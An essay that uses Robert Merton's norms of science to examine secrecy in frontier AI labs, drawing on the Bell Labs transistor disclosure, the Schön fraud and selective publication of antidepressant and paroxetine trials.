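# Merton's norms of science and corporate secrecy in AI research

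## Merton's four norms and what secrecy does to each

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described four norms that help make scientific claims trustworthy. Under these norms, findings belong to the scientific community and scientists must communicate them (communalism). Scientists must judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it (universalism), and must not let private interest shape results (disinterestedness). The community must withhold belief until a claim has survived scrutiny (organized skepticism). Sociologists have disputed the list for decades, but it remains the usual starting point. Aviles and Vertesi (2026), who reread Merton for what he offers to the defence of science and democracy today, note that sociologists still teach his four principles as simply "the norms" of science.

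The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fit Merton's norms awkwardly. These frontier labs employ scientists, publish some of their findings, and make scientific claims, such as that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon or that a safeguard works. But they keep much of the evidence for these claims private. Merton wrote about other things, but his essay is a good guide to what outsiders lose when they cannot see the evidence.

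### The norms and how they work

Merton wrote with Nazi Germany in mind. The physicist Johannes Stark and others had divided science into a practical Aryan kind and a dogmatic non-Aryan kind, and Merton wanted to define what they were attacking. He examined the morals of science rather than its methods. The norms serve science's institutional goal, "the extension of certified knowledge", but scientists also believe them to be right. Merton inferred the four norms from what scientists did and wrote, and from their indignation at colleagues who violated them. He did not interview scientists or collect statistics, which left him open to criticism thirty years later.

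Communalism is the norm that secrecy breaks outright. Merton called it "communism", in quotation marks, and later writers changed the word. Under this norm, a discoverer has no right to keep a discovery or control its use, because it comes out of the work of many people, past and present. Merton's example of an offender is Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired his talent but still thought he had done wrong, even though he had no ulterior motive. Merton's main reason for sharing is that knowledge accumulates. Sharing also helps expose errors, which matters at least as much for the reliability of claims. A scientist who builds on a colleague's result also tests it, often without meaning to, because the new work tends to fail if the old result was wrong. When a laboratory keeps a result to itself, only its own staff can discover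 an error this way.

Universalism forbids scientists to accept or reject a claim because of the nationality, religion, class or personal qualities of the person who makes it. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, the German chemist Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes double-blind peer review, where author and reviewer do not know each other's names, as a present-day application of Merton's norms. Anonymity keeps an author's fame from protecting a bad claim and lets a good objection count even if the reviewer is unknown. But when a company keeps its data, method and model secret, readers have little except its reputation by which to judge its claims. They then believe or reject those claims according to whether they admire or dislike the company,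 instead of applying a scientific standard.

Merton also drew from universalism a rule about access, that science should be open to anyone competent. His example is Charles II, who told the Royal Society to admit the statistician John Graunt, a tradesman, and any more such tradesmen it could find. When a company keeps its research secret, only people it employs can join the argument, and the best critic in the field may be excluded.

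By "disinterestedness", Merton meant a norm that science enforces as an institution, whatever motives individual scientists have. He warned against equating it with altruism, and wrote that scientists have all sorts of motives and that there is no satisfactory evidence that they are more honest than other people. Yet he thought fraud was extremely rare in science, and he attributed this to policing. Other people can verify the results and fellow experts scrutinize them, which gives scientists a reason to follow the norm. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, also reads Merton as describing the institution rather than the individual. The word itself is misleading. Altmeyer and colleagues take it to mean an absence of self-interested motives, and Aviles and Vertesi gloss it as a stand against ideology.

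Merton gave no figures to show that fraud was rare in science, and his confidence looks too optimistic now. His argument about the cause of honest results is stronger. He attributed them to policing by peers rather than to scientists' personal character. If he was right, a company whose research peers cannot check cannot answer doubts about its safety claims by pointing to the sincerity of its staff, even though the staff may well be sincere.

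Merton also argued that clients of physicians and lawyers can seldom judge the work, so a dishonest practitioner can exploit them, whereas scientists mostly answer to each other. He expected scientists to have stronger incentives to evade the norms when the lay public became their most important audience, and he expected people to abuse expert authority once control by qualified peers had broken down. A company that reports on the safety of its own product to customers, journalists and legislators is in roughly that position.

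Merton wrote only briefly about organized skepticism. He defined it as the temporary suspension of judgment and the detached scrutiny of beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, then wrote mostly about the churches, governments and economic groups that resent it. "Organized" is the more important word in the phrase, because somebody must have both a reason to look for flaws and the means to find them.

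A dispute over a 2023 paper shows how critics can test a claim when the material is public. In the paper, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark claimed that large language models had learned literal maps of the world. They had used linear probes, simple regressions that try to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, to recover the coordinates of places from their names. Critics objected at once, and a revised version made more careful claims. Altmeyer and colleagues then took the paper's coordinate data for places in ten countries, added noise and many random features, and ran the result through a small, untrained neural network. A probe on that network also recovered a rough map. Since the network had learned nothing, a successful probe cannot by itself prove that a model understands geography. The inputs already contained the coordinates, however, so the experiment leaves open what a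 real language model has learned. None of this work required permission. If a company had made the same claim about a closed model and a private dataset, critics could have raised the same doubt in general terms, but they could not have repeated the probe or reused the data.

### Why scientists give findings away

Communalism doesn't depend on generosity, just as disinterestedness doesn't depend on virtue, because scientists gain recognition by sharing their work. Merton wrote that recognition is the only property scientists have in their discoveries, and recognition depends on publication. Zuckerman (1988), in *Intellectual Property and Diverse Rights of Ownership in Science*, contrasted this with legal property, which an owner may use, keep from others, or even destroy. In science, an idea that its author keeps secret doesn't count as property at all. Scientists come to own their work by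 giving it away, and the community then owes them credit for it. They fight so bitterly over who was first because priority is nearly all they have to fight over.

A scientist publishes a finding before knowing whether recognition will follow, whereas a seller of ordinary goods generally knows the price before parting with them. Robert Boyle was so anxious about what he called "philosophical robbery" that he deposited sealed, dated accounts of his discoveries with the Royal Society, a practice that Zuckerman notes was common in both England and France. A sealed account proves who came first without letting anyone check whether the result is right. A company that announces a finding but withholds the method similarly gets credit immediately and postpones exposure to criticism, perhaps permanently.

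Merton saw that business would strain this arrangement. Common ownership of findings, he wrote, is "incompatible with the definition of technology as 'private property' in a capitalistic economy". He cited an 1897 court decision, in a case against the American Bell Telephone Company, that treated a discovery as the inventor's absolute property and allowed him to withhold it from the public. Scientists had reacted in different ways. Some took out patents to make sure the public could use their work, others were advised to go into business, and a few, such as the physicist J. D. Bernal, advocated socialism. Merton did not choose among these responses, and he left the two conceptions of ownership unreconciled. Researchers at frontier labs live with both, because their profession rewards them for disclosing findings that their employer may well reward them for keeping secret.

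By the 1980s the conflict had reached the universities. Zuckerman reported surveys by David Blumenthal and colleagues of scientists in departments relevant to biotechnology at the forty most research-intensive American universities. Of these scientists, 23 per cent had some industry support, and a quarter of those had done research whose results became the sponsor's property and which they could not publish without the sponsor's consent. Among the supported scientists, 44 per cent thought that such collaborations undermined intellectual exchange. Zuckerman remarked that envy could hardly explain this opinion, since these scientists had the funding themselves.

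### Do scientists behave like this?

Merton had worked from a distance, but Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed scientists directly. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (Mitroff 1974) reports on his three and a half years with forty-two of the most prestigious scientists who studied the lunar rocks. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, his report on the same project for NASA, describes how he interviewed each scientist four times, between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16, so that he could record their beliefs as new data came back from the moon. He wanted to know whether those with a favourite theory would give it up.

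The scientists Mitroff interviewed kept naming the same few colleagues as the ones who would cling to a hypothesis until death. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. One called the disinterested scientist a myth and doubted that such a person would be worth much in research. Others said bias was useful because commitment gives scientists the energy for hard work, and because a side of an argument may never get a hearing without a committed advocate.

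From this material Mitroff drew up counter-norms, which are opposite to Merton's norms but which scientists also follow and defend. *Where Telescopes Cannot (Yet) See* (Adamo 2016), an essay on paintings of the moon, lists them in a table. Under particularism, it matters who did the work. Individualism extends scientists' property rights to protective control over their results, which means secrecy. Interestedness means that scientists serve themselves and their own group. Organized dogmatism means that they believe their own findings with utter conviction while doubting those of others.

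Mitroff's sample was small and eminent, and the field was unusual. One of the scientists noted that theorists dominated lunar physics because, until two years earlier, nobody could do experiments on the moon. Mitroff also granted that many of the reasons he heard in favour of bias were rationalizations. Still, the interviews strongly suggest that scientists are not impartial, and Merton never claimed they were. The moon scientists distinguished sharply between bias and cheating. They published and expected attack, and one of them said that a good scientist would change a theory when the preponderance of evidence went against it. The policing Merton described exists for partisans like these. Mitroff presented his findings as support for an idea that Merton had developed with Elinor Barber, that institutions contain conflicting norms, and he added that science seems to need the conflict. A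 closed laboratory is more troubling, because the advocates of a result may be just as partisan as the moon scientists and there may be no rival with an opposing theory and access to the evidence.

Michael Mulkay, a British sociologist, objected more radically that the norms do not govern conduct at all. He saw them as a vocabulary from which scientists choose whatever justifies what they have already done. A dispute that Zuckerman recounts for another purpose fits his view. University scientists were searching for the cystic fibrosis gene with a company that had put $10 million into the work. The academics complained that data had been hidden to protect proprietary rights. The company's people denied this and said they had thought the data unreliable and wanted to avoid a mistake. The academics were appealing to communalism and the company to organized skepticism, and nobody could tell from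 those appeals alone who was right. Frontier labs can invoke the norms as easily as universities do, so a professed commitment to openness or rigour is weak evidence of either. A record of who had access to what is much better evidence.

John Ziman, a physicist who turned to the study of science, argued in *Real Science* (2000) that industrial research has its own norms: it is proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. The firm owns the results and need not publish them. Researchers work under managers towards commissioned practical goals, and more on local technical problems than on general understanding. The firm values them more as expert problem-solvers than for their personal creativity. The historian Steven Shapin argued in *The Scientific Life* (2008) that this sort of contrast exaggerates how much industrial scientists differ from academic ones. *Corporate Disruption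 in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites him for the point that science has never been free of concerns about money and commerce. Shapin is probably right about the people, but Ziman's point about property stands, because the employer can withhold a result however academic the habits of the person who found it.

### Publishing from inside the company

For some years, machine learning seemed to be good evidence for Shapin. Companies hired heavily from universities, and the recruits kept publishing. In the summer of 2016 Work interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain, some in companies and some in universities. All the industry interviewees still cared about publishing in academic venues, though those at start-ups could not always do it. They understood that their employers allowed it because papers attracted other researchers and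 made the company look cutting-edge. One employer paid a financial incentive for publishing (economists have since tried to measure what the freedom to publish is worth in wages). One interviewee warned that a laboratory could get a bad reputation if it wasn't open enough, and researchers in both companies and universities criticised Apple for not publishing. Work acknowledged that twelve people who had mostly recommended one another cannot represent a field. But their explanation agrees with that of the sociologists Steven Vallas and Daniel Kleinman, who concluded in 2007 that high-technology companies promote the free flow of ideas within constraints and in the service of profit.

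*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared academic, industrial and mixed teams using some 9,250 entries in four areas of AI from Papers with Code, a site that linked open-access papers to their software. Academic and industrial teams both wrote papers and released code, but their practices and norms differed greatly. The limited convergence between them came through the mixed teams, which leaned towards industrial practice and had more success with both papers and code. Because the sample contained only public papers with public code, it shows how firms behaved when they published but little about how often they chose not to. Companies did publish openly, because they needed people who wanted to publish. Nothing obliged a firm to continue once it gained more from keeping a finding secret than from the researchers' goodwill, and by 2023 OpenAI was describing a leading model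 without saying how it had built it.

### What survives of the norms

Stehr reviewed the critiques of Merton's norms and sorted them into four issues: whether the norms are peculiar to science, how far scientists follow them, whether they are really moral imperatives, and how they relate to the development of knowledge. Merton's account of conduct now looks much weaker, at least as a description of individual scientists. The connection between the norms and reliable knowledge has held up better. Vain, partisan and well-paid scientists can still catch one another's errors, provided that the evidence is released and qualified outsiders can examine it and report faults without ruining themselves. Even scrupulous scientists will miss honest mistakes if they cannot see one another's data. On this reading, the norms are a test of whether a community can catch its errors, and an institution can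 pass it in part. A firm might keep a method from its competitors but open it to qualified critics with no stake in the outcome, though how much checking this preserves depends on the details.

Four questions help clarify the details when a laboratory keeps part of its work secret and asks the public to believe the rest. Did it share only the claim, or also the data, method and model behind it? Who could check the claim, and did their access depend on their competence or on the company's consent? What did the assessors stand to gain or lose by their verdict, such as salary, shares or future contracts? Who tried to refute the claim, and were they free to say publicly what they found?

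## Bell Labs: open publication by a company, and the Schön fraud

Bell Labs is the usual example of a company whose scientists published much as academics do. It was the research arm of the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T ran in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 2002, a committee found that Bell Labs physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had manipulated or invented data in papers that had greatly impressed others in his field. The transistor helps explain why a company would publish, and the fraud tests how useful publication is when a company's own checks have failed.

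### How Bell Labs disclosed the transistor

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got the first transistor working on 16 December 1947. It had two closely spaced gold contacts pressed onto a slab of germanium, and it could amplify a signal up to a hundred times. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, they demonstrated it to laboratory officials a week later, but Bell Labs did not tell the public until 30 June 1948. The museum's *The Surface State Job* says the company's patent attorneys had begun to document the work within days of Christmas. By the press conference, according to PBS's *The Big Announcement*, the company had dealt with the patents and informed the military.

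Brinkman (2003) recalled in *Integrity in Industrial Research* that the delay made the inventors afraid physicists at Purdue University would announce the discovery first. Purdue had worked on germanium during the war and had already observed some of the effects that made the transistor possible. Asked later why they hadn't invented it, the Purdue scientists said they weren't thinking in terms of devices. Bell Labs was therefore risking its scientists' claim to priority in order to secure the company's patents.

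A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for a public description of it. Once Bell Labs had its patents, it could explain how a transistor worked and still charge anyone who wanted to make one. Brinkman, a former vice president of research there, thought this answered the common claim that a company can sell knowledge only by keeping it secret. But he granted that companies do not reveal the detailed designs and processes they use to make a product.

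In September 1951 Bell Labs invited some 300 people to a five-day symposium on the transistor. According to EEJournal, it was open only to US citizens with military clearance. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* says they went home knowing what the transistor could do but with little idea of how to build one. An engineer from Hughes who attended recalled, in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, that Bell kept its "deepest secrets" for companies that signed up as patent licensees. A licence cost $25,000, which IEEE-USA InSight describes as an advance against royalties. In April 1952 more than 100 representatives of licensed companies came for nine days to learn how to make transistors, and toured the factory of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. The Computer History Museum's *1952* puts the number of companies at forty, while PBS says twenty-six signed up, including IBM and General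 Electric.

The teaching seems to have mattered as well as the legal permission. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that the transistor spread much faster after the licences and symposia of 1952, and that both contributed. A later cut in royalties had no further effect. Other companies could read the patents, but the written descriptions did not give them everything they needed to do the work.

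### Why a monopoly could afford to share

Jack Morton, who led the transistor's development, argued for sharing it because AT&T would gain from other people's advances. Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, agreed. The government had filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1949, and according to PBS, Kelly also wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly.

AT&T could wait for these benefits because its customers had no other supplier. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A firm that learned from Bell how to make transistors might use them in radios or computers, but it could hardly use them to win telephone subscribers. The physicist Robert Laughlin thought that the monopoly had also protected the laboratory's scientists from commercial pressure, and that this partly explained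 the laboratory's reputation (*Truth, Ownership, and Scientific Tradition*, 2002). Brinkman said that broad research in a company requires enough revenue to support long-term work and a wide enough range of businesses to use the results. He thought very few companies met both conditions.

The antitrust suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. This made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. More than half of the 7,820 had their main application outside telecommunications. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and matched patents from other owners that the decree did not affect.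 Over the first five years, the decree increased citations to the Bell patents by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also reported a lasting rise in innovation, but only in other markets. In telecommunications, Bell still controlled the network and bought its own equipment, so rivals had little use for a free patent.

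This is good evidence that a dominant firm's patents can hold other inventors back. Anyone could already read Bell's patents before the 1956 decree, which gave outsiders permission to use the inventions. The 17 per cent therefore estimates how much exclusive ownership had held other inventors back, but a company that hides its methods altogether may have a different effect. Citation counts also don't show whether anybody found a mistake in Bell's work, and the Schön case is much more informative about that.

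### Schön's results and the people who believed them

By 2000 Bell Labs no longer had a monopoly behind it. It belonged to Lucent Technologies, an equipment maker that AT&T had spun off. Schön, a young German physicist there, worked with colleagues to put organic crystals, whose molecules contain carbon, into field-effect transistors. A thin insulator separates the crystal from an electrode called the gate, and a voltage on the gate changes the amount of charge at the crystal's surface. This lets an experimenter change how a material conducts electricity without altering its chemistry. Schön and his colleagues reported that unlikely materials such as pentacene became superconductors at very high voltages. They also reported organic lasers and transistors made from a single molecule.

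Schön wrote some 100 papers in just a few years, and in 2001 he produced one every eight days, according to Donald Monroe, a physicist who later helped to investigate him. Monroe gave these figures in a talk at MIT, as MIT News reported.

A member of the investigating committee recalled, in *May 28, 2002* (2012), a large binder of records from several internal investigations by Bell Labs managers, and correspondence showing that managers were seriously concerned from at least the summer of 2001. Managers urged Schön to help colleagues reproduce his insulating films, and told him that solidifying his results was more important than announcing new ones. Cherry Murray, who directed physical research, later said that management had attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*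 (2002).

The managers kept praising Schön in public. In a Lucent press release that autumn, Murray said the molecular transistor "could lead to a new paradigm in electronics". Another manager, Federico Capasso, reportedly told an internal meeting that it was all right if the work was not completely correct, because it would stimulate research that would clear things up. The committee member did not believe that any of them knew the results were false, and thought they had persuaded themselves that the problems were mistakes or misunderstandings. This explanation seems the most likely, and it is discouraging because these reviewers were distinguished scientists with access to Schön and good reasons for doubt. But they had also endorsed him publicly, and they asked whether he was careless rather than whether he was honest.

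Physicists disagreed about how far money explained the fraud. Laughlin described a company in financial trouble that seized on miraculous results and encouraged the press to write about them. The journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich also linked the fraud to the laboratory's economic situation, and CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), a review of her book, found that she had made a good case. Brinkman rejected the explanation. He argued that Schön had done almost all the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, and that managers were paying more attention to applied research, so critics could at most accuse them of neglect. Brinkman had run research at Bell Labs until the autumn of 2001 and was partly defending his own record. Even by his account, nobody with authority insisted on seeing the experiments work.

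Bertram Batlogg, the most senior of Schön's co-authors, had asked for more data and experimental details, and later wrote that this had not been enough. Schön put the crucial insulating films on his samples with a machine in his old laboratory at the University of Konstanz, and some physicists found it hard to understand why Batlogg had never gone there to watch. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, said that he sent samples to groups around the world and could not watch each one make its measurements. This is a fair point about collaboration in general, but it means that a list of respected co-authors can make a result look better tested than it is.

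### The identical noise

Other laboratories were trying to reproduce the results, but none had succeeded, which caused frustration and doubt. A failed replication is hard to interpret, though, because the people attempting it may lack the necessary skill. At Los Alamos, Arthur Ramirez's group could apply electric fields of about 15 million volts per centimetre before the insulating film broke down. Schön's films supposedly withstood 23 million on average, and superconductivity might have needed as much as 80 million, so the group's failure could have meant only that he made better films. As late as July 2002, Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that Ramirez seemed to be on the right track.

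The proof came from figures that Schön had already published. Real measurements contain random noise that differs each time an experimenter repeats them. Researchers inside Bell Labs noticed that a curve in one of his *Nature* papers matched a curve in a *Science* paper on a slightly different material, including the noise, and they told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. Schön said that he had mixed up two figures, which was a plausible excuse for one duplicate, and he published a correction. Then Paul McEuen of Cornell found the same noise at the high-voltage end of a curve in a third paper, on pentacene crystals. On 10 May 2002, according to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, McEuen and Sohn alerted Schön, Batlogg, Bell Labs managers and the editors of both journals. They soon suspected six papers.

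Bell Labs employees made the first discovery, so outsiders do not deserve all the credit. But Sohn and McEuen did not answer to the managers who had praised Schön, and they could compare his published graphs without anyone's permission.

### What the Beasley committee found

In late May, Bell Labs appointed a five-person committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. Two other members came from universities, but one worked at Bell Labs and another, Monroe, worked at a company Lucent had spun off. Beasley defended the arrangement, saying insiders could help the others understand the institution. The committee planned from the start to make its report public, which was a better safeguard than its membership.

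According to *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002), the committee received allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors and selected 24 allegations for detailed examination. These concerned data that reappeared under another label, implausible precision, and results that contradicted known physics. The committee sent questionnaires to all the co-authors and interviewed Schön, Batlogg, Kloc and Zhenan Bao. Schön had deleted virtually all the raw data, which he blamed on an old computer with too little memory, and no working devices survived. The committee therefore worked from early electronic drafts of the papers, which still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs.

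The drafts contained strong evidence of fraud. In a paper on superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic, two curves supposedly came from different experimental conditions, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at one point. In a preprint on the insulating films, the statistics were so smooth that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to produce them. He admitted that he had replaced part of another curve with a mathematical function, and told the committee he felt that "a smoother curve would look much better".

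The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Six more were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. The committee could not determine whether any of the claimed effects were real, and Schön maintained that he had observed them. Bell Labs fired him. Eight papers in *Science*, seven in *Nature*, six in the *Physical Review* journals and four in *Applied Physics Letters* were retracted, according to EBSCO.

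The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It found that none of them had witnessed any of the most significant results, but that their laboratory practices were normal for their fields. The committee found it harder to decide whether they had taken enough responsibility for checking the work, because physicists had no agreed standard. It concluded that for the most part they had, and left one case open. According to Physics Today, the committee concentrated on Batlogg. He had acted properly once people raised explicit concerns with him, but the committee wondered whether such extraordinary claims had called for exceptional checks.

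Outsiders could establish from the published figures that something was badly wrong. McEuen, who had found duplicated curves, was shocked by the evidence of fabricated data. The committee needed Bell Labs' internal files to establish how much was wrong, and the company handed them over after it and two leading journals had received a complaint.

### Didn't the journals fail too?

Peer review failed badly to catch Schön's fraud. Referees at *Science* and *Nature* passed paper after paper, and Reich argued, in a passage quoted by Science 2.0, that Schön used journal review as an opportunity for more fabrication. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, said that referees should not have caught him, because they must assume good faith and could hardly evaluate a paper once they admitted the possibility of fraud. If so, a journal's approval does little to rule out deliberate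 fraud, and a company could not make its claims trustworthy just by publishing only in refereed journals.

But journals also keep figures where anyone can examine them for years, and this eventually helped expose the fraud. A reader could compare a graph in *Nature* with one in *Science*, which a referee with a single manuscript would have had little reason to do. Brinkman was right to resist the view that science had simply corrected itself. He pointed out that most specialists had been wary of the results but had thought the authors mistaken, and did not suspect fraud until people from outside the subject showed them examples. Schön's clumsiness also helped, because if he had generated fresh noise for each figure, physicists might only have stopped citing results that nobody could repeat.

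Laughlin concluded from the affair that secrecy makes industrial knowledge inherently less reliable. He may well be right, but Schön is an odd example, since his false results appeared in the most widely read journals in science. Outsiders seldom hear of fraud in proprietary work, so nobody can compare its rate with the rate in published work.

### Which of these conditions frontier labs share

Frontier labs have some of the advantages of Bell Labs. They employ eminent scientists, and some have rich backers or parent companies. Google DeepMind, part of a large and varied business, comes closest to meeting Brinkman's two conditions. Frontier labs also have the weakness that helped Schön, because the managers who review a claim may already have promoted it. After the scandal, Bell Labs required its scientists to post manuscripts on an internal server for colleagues to criticise. Some AI companies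 now assign employees to attack their safety claims, but in both cases the critics work for the company.

Frontier AI labs lack the protected market that Bell had. A rival that learns how a lab trained its model can use the method to compete for the same customers, which Bell's licensees mostly could not do. Patents do not solve this problem, since AI firms gain little from them. No settlement like the one in 1956 obliges the labs to license their technology.

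Replicating results from a closed AI model would also be harder. Any well-equipped group could try to make Schön's devices, because pentacene and aluminium oxide are ordinary materials. Outsiders can test the version of a closed model that is on sale, but they need the company's permission to test an unreleased version or one with the safeguards removed. They can compare the published charts, as Sohn and McEuen did, but a chart of only a few summary scores has no noise to compare.

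## Drug trials: hidden results and the rules that brought them out

Physicists caught Schön's false results by comparing his graphs. Drug companies have distorted the medical literature in a way that is harder to catch, by leaving out genuine results. A doctor who reads ten favourable trials of a drug cannot tell from the journals whether another ten came out badly. In the United States, however, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before a company may sell it, kept its own record of the trials. Researchers eventually compared its files with what the journals had printed.

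### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company seeking FDA approval must register with the agency every trial it intends to rely on. It files a protocol that fixes in advance how it will measure and analyse the results. After the trial, it submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked journal articles against the FDA's written reviews. Erick Turner had been a medical reviewer at the agency. The team found 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. They searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

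The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure specified in the protocol. It judged 38 trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable.

| FDA's judgement | In journals as positive | In journals as not positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A reader of the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently successful. The FDA judged that 51 per cent of all the trials had succeeded. Eleven unsuccessful trials were published as successful. In each, the primary outcome had shown no significant benefit, and the article presented another, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles omitted the primary result.

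Turner and his co-authors also estimated how much better the drugs looked as a result. Their measure of effect size, Hedges's g, is the difference between the average outcomes on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' outcomes vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For all the drugs together, g was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32 per cent. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent.

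Each of the twelve drugs still beat the placebo when the team pooled all its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. But doctors weigh that benefit against side effects, and an error of a third could easily change the decision for a patient with mild symptoms. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. Editors' decisions are a less convincing explanation for the eleven altered articles, because whoever wrote those articles had to present the results that way.

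The FDA had the full record all along. It approved the oldest of these drugs, Prozac, in 1987, two decades before the comparison appeared. For eight of the twelve drugs, the team worked from paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Because the agency checked the full results confidentially, its own decisions did not depend on selected ones, but this did very little for doctors who relied on journals.

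### Study 329

A company can also make a drug look safer than its own records suggest, as happened with one trial of paroxetine, sold as Paxil. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began the trial, known as Study 329, in 1994. Twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo.

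The psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors reported in 2001 that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a medical communications company had produced all the paper's drafts, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved.

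In 2013 a group of researchers who republish abandoned or misreported trials asked GSK whether it would correct the article on Study 329. GSK answered that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. Their sincerity was little evidence that the drug worked. A team from the group reanalyzed the trial data and published the results in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015).

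The protocol had named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, which scores depression from 0 to 52. SmithKline Beecham had said in advance that a difference of four points would matter clinically. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo, and differences that small could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.20). None of the secondary outcomes in the protocol showed a benefit either. The significant results in the 2001 paper came from four measures that the protocol did not mention. According to SmithKline Beecham's internal report, these measures came from an analysis plan written before the company learned which patients had received which treatment. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never received any.

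The reanalysis produced exactly the same efficacy figures as SmithKline Beecham's internal report. The company had calculated the results correctly, but the original paper misled readers through its choice of which results to feature.

The 2001 paper showed suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five of the 93 patients on paroxetine, the internal report showed seven, and Le Noury and colleagues counted eleven, partly because they included the period when patients were coming off the drug. Among the 87 patients on placebo, the counts were one, one and two. The company had recorded most of these events as "emotional lability". Keller and his co-authors also left out side effects reported by fewer than 5 per cent of patients. They combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every treatment group and so hid much of the difference between the groups.

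To count the harms properly, the team needed the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress, about 77,000 pages. GSK let the researchers read them only through a remote computer that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. They spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 people, a third of the patients, and found at least a thousand pages missing.

The reanalysts had interests of their own. One was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action. But they coded the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they published their data so that others could disagree. Their finding on efficacy depends very little on their judgement, because it follows the company's protocol and agrees with the company's numbers. The count of eleven is less certain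 because, as they acknowledged, other people might classify some of the cases differently.

By 2015 the courts and the FDA had already acted. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, a paper on access to trial records, recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting trial data. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* expected the controversy to have little effect on prescribing, because the FDA had first warned about paroxetine in the young more than a decade earlier. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal that published Study 329 attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers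 about a paper's reliability, only on 30 September 2025. By then a critic had sued over the article, in a case that a judge dismissed, as Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* reported.

### Who pays for the trial

Antidepressants might be an unusually bad case, because their effects are modest and about half their trials fail. Andreas Lundh and his co-authors looked across medicine in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways.

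The results are risk ratios, where 1 would mean that sponsorship made no difference. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harms the ratio was 1.37, but this came from only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support any conclusion.

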